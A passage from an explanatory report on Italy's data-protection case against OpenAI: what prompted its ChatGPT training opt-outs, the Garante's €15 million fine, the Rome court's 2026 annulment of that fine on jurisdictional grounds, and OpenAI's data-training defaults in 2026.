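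It is harder to tell what prompted the history switch. OpenAI had offered opt-outs since launch, built its web form in February and changed the API default on 1 March, all before the leak. On 11 January, its lawyers had started work on the legal basis for training, and they finished a first draft on 24 February. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's own defense, and the company had good reason to show that it had acted early. But the API change was public at the time, and it shows that OpenAI was already reconsidering its use of customers' data.

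Business customers were another source of pressure. The Decoder described the switch as a response to criticism from companies and government agencies, and OpenAI announced the switch and its plans for a business subscription in the same post. OpenAI cited the opt-out form, not the switch, when it told the Garante how it had met the condition on users' conversations.

The timing suggests that Italy had some influence, because OpenAI announced the training opt-out two weeks after the Garante demanded an easily accessible way to object and five days before the deadline. The suspension probably sped up the release of a control that OpenAI would have introduced anyway. An internal plan from before the 30 March order could show whether this is right, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

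### The fine

The Garante's investigation continued after ChatGPT became available again in Italy. Other European authorities were also looking into ChatGPT, and in May 2024 a joint task force published a preliminary report on their work. The report left open whether legitimate interest could justify OpenAI's training.

The Garante decided its own case on 2 November 2024 and announced the result on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million for failing to report the leak to the Garante, to show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before launch, to give people adequate notice, to check users' ages, and to run the 2023 campaign as ordered. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

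In its decision, the Garante found that OpenAI couldn't prove it had settled on a legal basis for the training by 30 November 2022. It did not find the training itself unlawful, although the announcement, quoted in Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024), described training "without having an adequate legal basis". OpenAI argued that the GDPR began to apply only once Europeans discovered and used ChatGPT. The Garante rejected this because OpenAI had chosen to offer the service worldwide.

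Even if the fine had stood, it would not have settled the two questions that matter most for other developers. The Garante left it to the Irish authority to decide whether legitimate interest was a valid basis for training, and the charge about false information was not among the five violations.

### The appeal

OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision. The court based its judgment (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026) on the question of which country's authority had the power to decide.

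Under the GDPR, a company based in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority in cases that affect several countries. A company with no base in the EU answers to each national authority separately. OpenAI was in that position until 15 February 2024, when the Irish authority formally recognized its Irish subsidiary. The Garante had begun formal proceedings 20 days earlier but didn't reach its decision until November.

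The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were already complete, such as launching without a legal basis, and that only continuing ones fell to the Irish authority. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. The court added that the Garante's distinction would require judges to examine the violations before they knew which authority could rule on them.

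The court accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and didn't consider the other nine, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga pointed out this gap. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) called the fine the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe, so its annulment left none.

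### The defaults in 2026

OpenAI still trains on consumers' conversations unless they opt out. Its March 2026 policy, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, applies this default to services for individuals, including ChatGPT. Opting out affects only new conversations, as it did in 2023. The version of OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT* available in August gives the same default.

People can opt out of training through a privacy portal or in ChatGPT's settings. They can also use a temporary chat, which OpenAI doesn't save to their history or use for training. OpenAI still doesn't train on data from business subscriptions or the API by default, and it trains on an API customer's data only if the customer agrees.
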